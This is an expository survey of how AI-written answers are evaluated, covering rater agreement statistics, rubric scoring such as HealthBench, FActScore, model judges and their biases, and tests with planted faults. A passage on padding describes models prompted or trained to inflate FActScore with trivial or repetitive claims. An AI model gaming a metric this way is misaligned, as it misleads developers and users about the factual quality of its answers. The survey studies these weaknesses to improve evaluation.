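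The instructions made the problem worse because the codebook's definition of relevance includes directly addressing all the concerns in the question, which a single sentence can rarely do. An answer needed only one relevant sentence to pass, so nearly all answers should have passed and the physicians should have agreed almost perfectly. But their kappa was 0.29, which means they agreed only about 65% of the time. This may be because some applied the definition strictly to each sentence while others made allowances. If so, a definition written for sentences could raise agreement even if the physicians still rated each sentence separately.

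An earlier study by Google supports the idea that omissions are hard to judge. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), three physicians rated 140 whole answers on twelve criteria. Their agreement, measured by Randolph's kappa, was above 0.8 on ten criteria and between 0.6 and 0.8 on the other two, which were whether the answer missed important content and whether it added unnecessary information.

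But *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) found the opposite pattern. Its annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.51 when judging the factual accuracy of 972 single statements, but 0.74 when judging completeness. For completeness, they judged pairs of a response and a statement, so they had something definite to look for, as with a checklist. If a checklist requires the velmorin answer to warn against alcohol, two physicians will rarely disagree about whether the warning is there. Omissions are therefore hard to judge mainly when nobody has written down what the answer should contain. Bologna and colleagues suggest trying risk checklists next.

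### Lopsided ratings

A simpler possible explanation for the rise in agreement on correctness is that the physicians rated almost every sentence correct. Sentences averaged 0.98 for correctness in GPT-4's answers, 0.93 in Llama's and 0.99 in the physician's. When nearly everything gets the same rating, raters agree even if they do not notice the same errors.

The last column of the next table gives the kappa that two people would reach if they assigned positive ratings at random, at the average rate for each task.

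| Task | Average rating | Reported kappa | Kappa for random ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, whole answers | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Correctness, sentences | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Relevance, whole answers | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Relevance, sentences | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

This rough calculation treats an average of 0.97 as 97% positive ratings and 3% negative ones, ignoring neutral ratings. It also fails for whole-answer ratings of risks, where an average of 0.20 would give about 0.5 instead of the reported 0.24. Still, random ratings reproduce both the rise for correctness and the fall for relevance. The physicians may have agreed because the sentences were correct, but the high kappa does not show that they could identify the same sentences as incorrect.

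Randolph's kappa makes this problem easy to miss. Bologna and colleagues chose it because Google's study had used it, and Google chose it because some faults were very rare. Other statistics estimate chance agreement from the ratings themselves, so they can drop sharply when nearly all ratings are the same. In an extreme example from *Comparing Agreement Indices to Assess Inter-Observer Reliability* (Torsiello, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), three people checking goats on one pasture for lopsided udders agreed 86% of the time. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha were both slightly below zero, while a coefficient with the same correction for chance as Randolph's was 0.73. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024) reports the same pattern in ratings of medical answers, with generally modest values of Randolph's kappa and generally poor values of Krippendorff's alpha.

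Torsiello and colleagues consider the low values misleading and recommend statistics that are less affected by lopsided ratings. That makes sense if the goal is to predict how often two raters will agree. But a developer who wants to know whether raters can find rare errors also needs the low values or, better still, the raters' agreement on sentences that at least one of them marked as wrong.

Lopsided ratings cannot explain the summary experiment as easily. Krishna and colleagues report both statistics for their clause marks. Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 and Randolph's 0.76 on SQuALITY, compared with 0.53 and 0.65 on PubMed. These values imply that the more common mark made up only about 64% of the marks on SQuALITY and 75% on PubMed. The annotators marked many clauses as unsupported and mostly agreed on which ones.

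Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, measured physicians' agreement on a benchmark where wrong answers were common. Ten physicians, who could see the correct answer, judged short model answers that each filled a single gap in a medical flashcard. The five models were right between 18% and 66% of the time, and the average Cohen's kappa between two physicians was 0.61. These answers are about as small as a unit can be, so small units alone are not enough to bring agreement on medical correctness up to 0.9.

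Neither of the newer medical studies was designed to compare whole and partial ratings of the same answers. To settle the question, someone would have to repeat Bologna's experiment with answers that contain many more incorrect sentences.

### How people combine parts into a whole

A whole rating and a combined score can also differ because the rater and the researcher combine the parts differently. Researchers usually treat a summary as faithful only if every sentence is. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether annotators follow this rule. They had five language models judge every sentence in four collections of summaries, where each summary had a single human label, faithful or unfaithful. If annotators follow the rule and the models judge accurately, the human label should correlate better with the lowest sentence score than with the mean.

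Averaging the marks worked better than counting only the lowest for all five models on two collections and for three of the five on the other two. On HaluEval, the largest collection, the most accurate model's marks correlated with the label at 0.47 when averaged and 0.39 when only the lowest counted. This gap is small, and false alarms by the models could produce such a gap because they distort the lowest mark more than the mean. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 summaries by hand and concluded that the models were accurate enough to rule out this explanation.

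A second check, by Zhang and colleagues, is easier to interpret. They looked at summaries labeled "faithful" in which all five models had flagged the same sentence, and confirmed 61 of the 78 flagged sentences as real errors. The annotators may have noticed these errors and forgiven them, or they may have missed them. Only forgiving them is averaging in the strict sense, and the labels alone don't show which happened. Some of the errors in HaluEval were scraps of website text in summaries taken from news sites.

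When Zhang and colleagues split sentences into smaller claims, people's labels for the sentences again matched the mean of the claims' marks better than the lowest mark, for every model and both collections they tried. A sentence rating is itself a holistic rating of several claims, so rating sentences instead of whole answers reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Averaging does not explain the ratings by Bologna's physicians, however. It should make people judge whole answers more leniently than a strict rule would, but these physicians were stricter. They gave the physician-written answers 0.78 for correctness when rating whole answers and 0.99 when rating each sentence. GPT-4's answers scored 0.92 and 0.98, and Llama's scored 0.93 both ways.

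Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters took length as a sign of correctness, because the physicians' answers were the shortest. But length alone doesn't explain the ratings well. GPT-4's answers averaged 124 tokens, only 18 more than the physicians', yet scored 14 points higher on a 100-point scale when rated whole. Llama's answers were 46 tokens longer than GPT-4's but scored only one point higher. Style or missing detail could matter more than length. Raters who thought an answer was too brief may have marked it down for correctness, although the codebook's definition of correctness doesn't mention completeness.

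Teachers' ratings show a similar problem, the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the ratings of separate qualities. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) found that models' overall scores for language learners' writing sometimes matched human ratings of a particular aspect better than the models' own scores for that aspect did. Showing raters one sentence at a time may weaken the halo effect. For a developer comparing the factual accuracy of short and long answers, that possibility is a better reason to rate individual sentences than the higher kappa is.

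### Agreement and accuracy

If raters miss the same error, their agreement goes up. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters with 96 model-written summaries of short stories from Reddit. Three freelancers judged every sentence, and a summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them rejected the same sentence. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.85, high enough that researchers would normally treat such labels as the truth.

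Subbiah and colleagues then had two other groups rate whole summaries. Three of the researchers each judged every summary, then discussed their disagreements. Three new freelancers judged the summaries after reading GPT-4's list of possible errors. The researchers removed false alarms from the group that had used GPT-4, then merged the results into one list of 60 unfaithful summaries.

| Method | Fleiss' kappa | Unfaithful summaries found, out of 60 | False alarms |
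|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 0.85 | 35 | 0 |
| Researchers, whole summaries, with discussion | 0.27 | 43 | 0 |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions, whole summaries | 0.23 | 50 | 15 |

The group that agreed most, with a kappa of 0.85, found the fewest unfaithful summaries and missed 25 of the 60 on the merged list. It labeled 63.5% of the summaries faithful, compared with 37.5% after the merger. Annotators can therefore agree closely and still miss many unfaithful summaries. The last column contains zeros because the merged list included everything the first two groups had found. The groups also differed in expertise and in the help they received, so the table does not show that people find more errors by reading whole summaries.

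The missed errors mostly involved small details or distorted meaning. In one story, a man turns the heroine down and his husband insults her, but the summary attributes both acts to the same man. Only the group with GPT-4's suggestions caught this. The suggestions also led people to report errors that did not exist, so the researchers had to check that group's findings by hand. They recommend judging summaries sentence by sentence when false alarms would do serious harm, and adding a second method when missed errors would.

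Low agreement can still be a useful warning sign. Krishna and colleagues screened annotators on clauses with known correct marks. Workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk got 62% right, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.15, while freelancers with professional writing experience got 90% right, with a kappa of 0.71. On the Reddit stories, Mechanical Turk workers accepted 97% of the summaries by majority vote, whereas the researchers accepted 45%. Annotators this lenient can agree with each other, so detecting them requires texts with known errors.

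## Language models as judges of claims, spans and whole answers

Marking long texts by hand is slow, so developers who want to score thousands of answers often use a model judge, a language model prompted to score another model's output. The prompt contains the question, the answer, instructions and often a reference. The judge writes its result in a fixed format that a program can read.

The simplest model judge reads the whole answer and gives one verdict, such as a score from 1 to 5 or a preference for one of two answers. Other judges mark each criterion on a list or each claim in the answer, and a formula then combines the marks into a score.

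### Rubrics of separate criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests models on health conversations and has a separate rubric for each one. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion describes something that an answer should or should not contain and is worth between −10 and 10 points. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) gives the scoring rule:

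$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{points of all criteria that the answer meets}}{\text{sum of all positive points}}$$

If the result is negative, the answer scores 0. Here is an invented rubric for the velmorin question:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives the dose as 20 mg twice a day | 10 |
| Warns against alcohol | 7 |
| Tells the user to take it with food | 3 |
| Recommends a dangerous dose | −10 |

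The original answer, with its tenfold overdose and no warning, earns 3 − 10 = −7 points out of 20, so it scores 0. Correcting the dose raises the score to 0.65. Adding only the warning improves the answer but brings the total to 0, so the score doesn't change.

A rubric combines local and holistic scoring. The formula adds up separate marks, but the judge evaluates the whole answer against each criterion, so it can detect a missing warning. This takes many requests. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's method on 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries and sent GPT-4.1 a separate request for each of 41,180 criteria.

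Points for good content can also offset the penalty for a dangerous error. If the velmorin rubric had another 30 positive points for minor details, an answer with the overdose could earn 40 − 10 = 30 points out of 50 and score 0.6. *ClinConsensus* has 30 criteria per case and gives no credit to answers below a threshold. That stops a few easy points from counting, but an answer that recommends a lethal dose could still pass. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians set the weights by hand without explaining why one criterion counts for more than another.

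The score also depends on whether the judge marks each criterion correctly. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 marks by 186 physicians on whether answers met 34 widely used criteria. At least two physicians judged each answer on a given criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Its macro F1, the average of its F1 for "met" and its F1 for "not met", was 0.709. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and a judge that guessed "met" at random 77% of the time would score about 0.5, so GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians was well above chance but far from perfect.

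Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks, so replacing strict or lenient physicians would do little to raise agreement. The odds of disagreement were 2.5 times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguous, but real medical uncertainty had no effect. Test designers could therefore raise agreement a little by writing fuller questions, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

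Newer judges look better in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench. Qwen3.8-27B reached an F1 of 0.851 against the benchmark's gold labels, while two physicians reached 0.756 against each other. These figures do not show that the model judges better than a physician, because a gold label is usually easier to match than one physician's opinion. On 52 English cases shared with HealthBench, the judges scored 0.67 against individual physicians, who scored 0.73 against each other.

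### FActScore and the checking of claims

A claim-based judge needs no rubric, because it takes its list of things to check from the answer. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, made this method popular with short biographies. They asked three models of the time to write about 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT split each biography into atomic claims, and annotators corrected the split. Other annotators then checked every relevant claim against Wikipedia. A biography's score is the share of its claims that have support:

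$$f(y)=\frac{\text{claims in } y \text{ that the source supports}}{\text{all claims in } y}$$

A model's FActScore is the average of *f* over the prompts it answers. The formula assumes that support is never debatable, that the source doesn't contradict itself and that all claims matter equally. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three assumptions. Because all claims count equally, the velmorin answer scores 0.75 for getting three of its four claims right.

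Claims are a better unit to judge than sentences, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. Marking each claim also showed that all three models made more errors towards the end of a biography, which a single score would not have shown.

FActScore doesn't measure what an answer leaves out or how often a model declines to answer. Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B both scored about 40%, but Alpaca made 17 claims per biography and Vicuna made 46. An Alpaca biography therefore contained about 7 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones, while a Vicuna biography contained about 18 supported and 28 unsupported. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims and the share of refusals alongside the score.

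Human checking cost $4 per biography, so the researchers also built automatic judges. These find relevant Wikipedia passages and prompt a language model to use them to label one claim as true or false. One version adds a per-token check, which hides each token of the claim in turn, estimates the hidden token's probability and averages the results. This version counts a claim as supported only if it passes both checks.

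| Who checked the claims | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGPT from memory | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| A small LLaMA model with passages and the token check | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |

Min and colleagues report an error below 2 percentage points, which they reach only by choosing the best judge for each model they evaluate. The LLaMA judge was off by 10 points on PerplexityAI, and ChatGPT with passages was off by 5 and 7 points on the other two models.

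ChatGPT judged single claims more accurately, but LLaMA came closer to the true share of supported claims in two of three cases. ChatGPT's mistakes were mostly false acceptances, which add up, while LLaMA's went both ways and cancelled out. Suppose 50 of 100 claims have support. A judge that wrongly accepts 8 of the others gives a total of 58%, while one that wrongly accepts 10 and wrongly rejects 10 makes more mistakes but gives the correct total of 50%.

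### Four judges on the same answers

A claim checker can look for the answer's claims in the reference or for the reference's claims in the answer. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared both directions with a holistic rubric. The judge decided whether a reference supported an answer fully, partially or not at all. A correct but incomplete answer counted as partially supported.

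The four designs gave the same judge the same texts with different instructions:

- The answer checker splits the answer into claims and looks for each one in the reference.
- The reference checker splits the reference into claims and looks for each one in the answer.
- The two-way checker does both.
- The holistic judge considers correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and style together, with an instruction not to split the answer into claims.

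Zhang used 200 questions from each of three collections and two answers per question, for 400 rows per collection. One answer was always an exact copy of the reference, labelled "supported". In TruthfulQA, the other answer was wrong, usually a common misconception. In ASQA, whose questions have several readings, and QAMPARI, whose questions have many correct answers, the other answer contained only the first half of the expected answers and was labelled "partially supported".

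The table averages the results of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite. Tokens include both the prompt and the judge's output.

| Design | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI | Tokens per ASQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | 97% | 63% | 95% | 517 |
| Holistic judge | 96% | 76% | 99% | 442 |
| Reference checker | 97% | 93% | 100% | 568 |
| Two-way checker | 98% | 82% | 99% | 764 |

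On ASQA, the answer checker was 7 to 16 points less accurate than the holistic judge, depending on the model, and used more tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran only these two designs, showed the same pattern. The reference checker was 12.5 to 21 points more accurate than the holistic judge and used 28–29% more tokens. On QAMPARI, it used 63–69% more tokens and was barely more accurate, because the holistic judge was already nearly perfect.

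Half the rows were exact copies of the reference, so a judge that accepted everything would score 50%. With the answer checker, which has no list of what an answer should contain, GPT-4.1 scored only 56.5% on ASQA and recognised 16% of the half-answers as incomplete. With the reference checker, it recognised 87%. Doing both checks was less accurate than checking the reference alone and used the most tokens.

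On TruthfulQA, which covers misconceptions, the answer checker was instead at least as accurate as the holistic judge with every model. Its advantage was statistically significant for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet, and the checker used slightly fewer tokens. Zhang suggests that going through an answer's claims helps a judge notice contradictions, but does not test this explanation.

The holistic prompt mentioned completeness and the answer checker's prompt did not, which might explain the gap on ASQA. Zhang therefore tried an answer checker prompt that asked for completeness. On 50 rows, Opus still scored 78% with it, compared with 88% to 94% for three wordings of the holistic prompt.

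Another of Zhang's tests suggests that most of the gap between the holistic judge and the answer checker comes from the form the judge fills in. With the holistic instructions and form, Opus scored 88% and GPT-4.1 scored 72%. When Zhang changed only the form, to the answer checker's, they scored 80% and 62%, close to their 78% and 58% with the full answer checker. The holistic form has a field for "unsupported or missing points", while the answer checker's form has only lists of the answer's claims, with no obvious place for an omission. This is weak evidence because the test had only 50 rows, but a developer could easily add such a field.

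The labels favour the reference checker because an answer counts as incomplete when half of the reference's answers are missing, which is almost exactly what the checker tests for. To see how much this mattered, Zhang labelled 60 rows by hand, 20 from each collection. The new labels differed from the originals on nine rows, all ASQA half-answers that Zhang considered good enough. One gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution but not the date Congress passed it.

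Those nine rows reversed the order of the designs. With GPT-4.1, the answer checker, holistic judge and reference checker matched 49, 50 and 56 of the constructed labels, but 54, 53 and 51 of Zhang's own labels. The order also reversed with the other two models. The answer checker led the holistic judge by only one or two rows, and Zhang's labels came from one person who may have seen the judges' verdicts. The test still shows that a judge's measured accuracy depends on whether "supported" means correct or complete.

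The reference checker was also very strict with answers that models had written themselves. Opus and Sonnet answered 50 ASQA questions each, and the checker accepted only 16% to 38% of their full answers. Nobody had checked these answers beforehand, so some probably were incomplete. Such strictness is useful when the reference contains a safety warning, as it does for velmorin, but it penalises good answers when the reference contains details that nobody asked for.

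### Marking the faulty words

Kasner and colleagues had six models from early 2025 mark spans in three kinds of text and compared their marks with those made by people. The table gives the best model's F1 for each kind of text, first when both the category and position of a mark had to match, then when only the position had to.

| Text | Best model | Position and category | Position only |
|---|---|---|---|
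| Reports that models wrote from data, such as weather forecasts | o3-mini | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Translations | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| News articles with propaganda techniques | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.14 | 0.34 |

On the data reports, the best models agreed with paid online workers about as well as the workers agreed with each other. The workers cost about $500 per 1,000 reports, compared with $3.60 for o3-mini.

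Such agreement means little if the workers are often wrong. Kasner and colleagues checked 108 marks by models and 108 by workers on the data reports, and judged 48% of the models' marks and 45% of the workers' to be fully correct. In the data reports and the propaganda task combined, only 24% of the characters in the models' correct marks matched a human mark of the same category. A low F1 against human marks can therefore mean that the model found real errors that people missed.

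The models also marked too many passages as errors. Professional translators found nothing wrong in 66% of the translations, while Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o left only 6% and 7% unmarked. GPT-4o sometimes marked a passage as an error and then wrote that the passage was correct.

The October 2026 study *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, in which even people's marks overlapped only moderately, also compares the marks by kind of error. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, none of which was among the strongest models by then. These are F1 values on the WMT 2023 translations:

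| Kind of error | Between people | Between models and people |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 |
| Minor | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.06–0.30 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.02–0.06 |

The best models came close to human agreement on major errors and mistranslations but were far behind on minor errors. Good translations differ mainly in their minor errors, so these judges are weakest at comparing good systems, which developers have the most trouble telling apart.

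Some failures concern the whole text, such as translating into the wrong variety of a language. The instructions told both people and models to give such translations zero. Many WMT 2025 translations were in standard instead of Egyptian Arabic, and people gave them zero, but the models gave them high scores because the meaning was right.

Models are also bad at counting characters. At least 80% of the start and end positions they gave did not match the words they quoted, so the researchers searched the text for the quoted words instead. It is therefore better to ask such a judge for a quotation and let a program find its position.

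A model judge can also help check human scores. For translations from English into Hindi and Thai, the scores from two rounds of human marking agreed no better than chance. Gemini agreed much more closely with one round than with the other, which suggests that something went wrong in one of them.

### Longer texts and missed errors

A judge's error count also depends on how much text it reads at once. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu had models judge the same WMT 2024 translations in segments of about 100 tokens, documents of about 500, and groups of five documents totaling about 2,700, with source and translation counted together. The judges listed far fewer errors when they read longer texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error lists totaled about 1,000 tokens per document when it read the segments separately, but averaged 300 when it read the whole document at once.

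Domhan and Zhu suggest that such long lists are unusual output for the judges, since 99% of ordinary chatbot replies are shorter than 516 tokens. To address this, they show the judge the whole document but ask about one sentence at a time. The table shows how often two judges ranked a pair of translation systems in the same order as human annotators did.

| Judge | Method | One document | Five documents |
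|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Whole text at once | 82.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | One sentence at a time | 85.0% | 86.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Whole text at once | 72.1% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | One sentence at a time | 80.6% | 82.3% |

With groups of five documents, the sentence method took DeepSeek 156 minutes instead of 46, mostly because DeepSeek listed many more errors. The method cannot detect a sentence the translator left out, because it only checks sentences that are in the translation. Training GPT-4o on marked texts of different lengths also made its error counts steadier, and this approach doesn't have that weakness.

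Asking judges to score a long text after listing its errors did not make their rankings more accurate than rankings based on the error list alone. Comparisons between long and short answers need particular care, because a judge that misses errors in long texts will make the longer answers look better.

However, the number of errors a judge marks does not measure its quality. The trained GPT-4o marked fewer errors in single segments and documents than the other methods but ranked systems just as well. Its training data came from human annotators who had marked fewer errors and made fewer false marks.

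### Do the listed errors explain the score?

Many judges list errors before writing an overall score, and readers naturally assume that the listed errors are the reason for the score. In *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025) tested this assumption. They had three open models judge news summaries and short stories, edited the errors the models had listed, and made each model write its score again.

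In the most drastic test, they added an error that covered the whole text, had the highest severity and came with the explanation that it "completely compromises the quality". The score stayed the same for 56% to 81% of the stories and 29% to 76% of the summaries, depending on the model and collection. In another test, on the factual accuracy of summaries, they deleted all but one of the listed errors, and only 32% to 37% of the scores changed. Deleting errors occasionally made a score worse.

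The judge could still read the text, so it may have been right to ignore a false error. Even so, the list does not explain the score, and a developer who fixes every listed error cannot expect the score to rise. Human scores under ESA also depended only partly on the errors that annotators had marked.

A program can instead calculate the score from the marked errors, as MQM does. The list of errors then fully explains the score, but Terentowicz and colleagues note that TIGERScore, a judge of this kind, agreed less well with human ratings.

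### Length, order and a judge's own style

By 2023 researchers had found that model judges tended to prefer longer answers, answers in a particular position in the prompt, and their own answers. In one experiment from that year, which Terentowicz and colleagues cite, a judge preferred model-written summaries to human ones regardless of quality. Researchers have since measured smaller biases, but on easy tests.

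Zhang measured the effect of length by adding a sentence of padding to 40 TruthfulQA answers and 50 ASQA answers. The holistic judge changed no more than 10% of its verdicts, and the answer checker no more than 6%. But Zhang labeled the added sentence, in its own text, as "extra stylistic filler" that should not change the factual content. Real padding has no such label, and it may consist of plausible details that make an answer look thorough.

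Rubrics can favour long answers even if the judge marks every criterion correctly, because a longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria that add points. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, adjusts each score for the answer's length. Padding an answer with obvious facts can also raise its FActScore, or any other score that averages over claims.

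Zhang tested the effect of position by having Opus and GPT-4.1 choose between two answers, then choose again with the order reversed. Opus changed its choice for one ASQA pair out of 25, and neither judge changed any other choice. Position should matter most when two answers are about equally good, but every pair in this test matched the reference answer with one that was wrong or incomplete. Running every comparison in both orders doubles the number of judge calls but shows which verdicts depend on the order.

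A judge's preference for its own style is harder to detect, because a model may rate its own answers highly when they really are better. In Zhang's study, Opus judged some of its own answers, but the study was not designed to separate these two explanations. When the judge and a tested model come from the same developer, *JHealthBench-L* also reports the model's rank under a second judge from another company. A change in rank may mean that the first judge is biased. Even if the rank stays the same, both judges may favor text that sounds like a language model, which only comparison with human ratings could reveal.

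## Tests with faults put in on purpose

Comparing scores from people and model judges will not reveal an error that both overlook. An experimenter can instead plant an error, for instance by changing 20 mg to 200 mg in a correct answer about velmorin, and check whether the score falls. If it doesn't, the scoring method has missed a known error.

Planting faults is also cheaper than searching for natural ones. According to *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, natural hallucinations are fairly rare, appear unpredictably, vary between models and are expensive to label.

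### True statements in a false order

FActScore and similar methods check each claim separately, so they cannot notice a falsehood that comes only from how the claims fit together. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a benchmark called MontageLie around this weakness. One of their examples, much simplified, has this true version:

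> Mike turned violent. Amy left him. Amy went out with John.

And this false one:

> Amy went out with John. Mike turned violent. Amy left him.

The false version suggests that Amy's outing provoked the violence. All three statements are still true, so a claim checker gives both versions a perfect score.

Zheng and colleagues made such texts in bulk by having GPT-4o mini split 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events. A program shuffled the events, and the model wrote them up one at a time as if each had happened after the last. The share of event pairs in the wrong order sets the difficulty. In the example, it is two of three, or 67%. The easiest false stories have 80–90% of pairs wrong and the hardest 5–15%. In a check of 200 false stories, annotators found that at least 96% at every difficulty level differed in meaning from the original, and nearly all kept its events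 intact.

The figures below give the chance that a scorer rates a random true text above a random false one, so guessing scores 50%.

| Scorer | Easiest | Hardest | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, whole text | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3 32B, whole text | 65.8% | 59.2% | 63.5% |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| ROUGE on single words | 53.9% | 54.1% | 54.0% |
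| FActScore with GPT-4o mini | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |

FActScore did no better than guessing, while the same model reading the whole text did 14 points better. Even that result is poor, and some of it may not come from understanding the story. ROUGE on single words ignores word order, yet it scored 54% at every level of shuffling, so it must have picked up small changes in wording from the rewriting. A model judge could have done the same. But GPT-4o mini's score fell as the shuffling became subtler, so it was at least partly following the order of events.

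Zheng and colleagues also propose a repair, DoveScore, which sorts claims into events and descriptions and checks the order of the events:

$$\text{DoveScore}=\alpha\,S_E\,S_O+(1-\alpha)\,S_D$$

Here *S<sub>E</sub>* and *S<sub>D</sub>* are the shares of event claims and descriptive claims that the source supports, *α* is the share of all claims that are events, and *S<sub>O</sub>* is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. The false story about Amy contains only events, so it scores 1 × 0.33 = 0.33, while the true one scores 1. On the benchmark, DoveScore averaged 65.3%, only a point higher than the same model scored when reading the whole text. But a developer can use DoveScore to see whether the facts or their order lowered the score.

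These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models would probably find more of the false stories when reading them whole. A better model would not help FActScore, though, because the claims it receives leave out the order of events.

### Padding with trivial claims

Claim-based scores can also rise while a text gets worse. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, took biographies written by a model and turned about half of the supported claims into false ones. They then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies got higher FActScores than the clean ones.

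Suppose 12 of a biography's 20 claims are true, so it scores 60%. Making six of the true claims false cuts the score to 30%. Adding 16 true claims such as "she is a person" and "she has a career" then raises it to 61%, or 22 out of 36.

A prompt is enough to produce such text. When Jiang and colleagues told a chatbot to repeat an obvious fact about the footballer Adil Rami in different words, it wrote that he is a professional football player, belongs to a football squad and plays in a football league. They also trained models to write like this without being told to. The table shows the scores with and without Core, the filter the paper proposes.

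| Who wrote the biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, writing normally | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat itself | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Biographies written by GPT-2, a 2019 model with very little information about most people, beat the normal Mistral biographies by 28 points. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, probably because it helps only when a model has at least one fact about the person to repeat.

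Core keeps only claims that are informative and do not imply one another. It weights each claim *c* by how surprising it would be to someone who knew only platitudes about the subject, such as "this person exists":

$$w(c)=-\ln P(c\mid\text{platitudes})$$

The claim "This person breathes" has a probability of nearly 1 and a weight of nearly 0, while a claim with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 4.6. Core then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight and passes only those to the fact checker.

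The filter also lowers the scores of honest text. With a related method that checks claims by web search, it lowered the score of normal answers to medical questions from 83.4% to 71.3%. Jiang and colleagues had no human ratings to show which score was more accurate, so they established only that padding no longer raises the score. That still matters to developers, because some have trained models to raise FActScore and similar scores, which could reward padding.

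### Confident wording and missed errors

Judges that read whole answers miss planted faults too. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), one model wrote pairs of replies, one meant to satisfy a rubric criterion and one meant to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model judge, told them apart in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. It gave both replies the same verdict in 39.6% and reversed them in 17.8%. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) planted increasing amounts of factual error in answers and concluded that model judges tracked the errors less reliably than more explicit methods. *BabelJudge* (2026) provides a set of such tests, which cut off an answer's ending, shuffle its sentences, change its numbers, delete its names or repeat parts of it.

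The tone of an answer can hide its errors from human raters. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious, authoritative, simple or complex, or left the style open. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked which kinds of error each of 1,500 responses contained. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the responses themselves. The table shows the share of responses, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

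| Style of the response | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious responses, but at less than a tenth of it in authoritative ones. The workers found the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most. Whether the language was simple or complex made little difference to the workers' rate.

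These errors arose naturally, and the models wrote a new response for each style, so both the errors and the tone differed. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers checked only about 60 responses per style, and their percentages correspond to 6, 12 and 14 faulty ones. By a rough calculation, the gap between workers and researchers differed between cautious and authoritative responses by a little over twice the standard error of that difference. Tone therefore probably had an effect, but its size is very uncertain. A cleaner experiment would put the same false statement into both styles.

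A separate group of workers rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the responses seemed. People may give higher marks to the tone that makes errors harder to notice. But the crowd workers who looked for factual errors also judged whole responses, and the study didn't test whether checking claim by claim would have kept the tone from misleading them.

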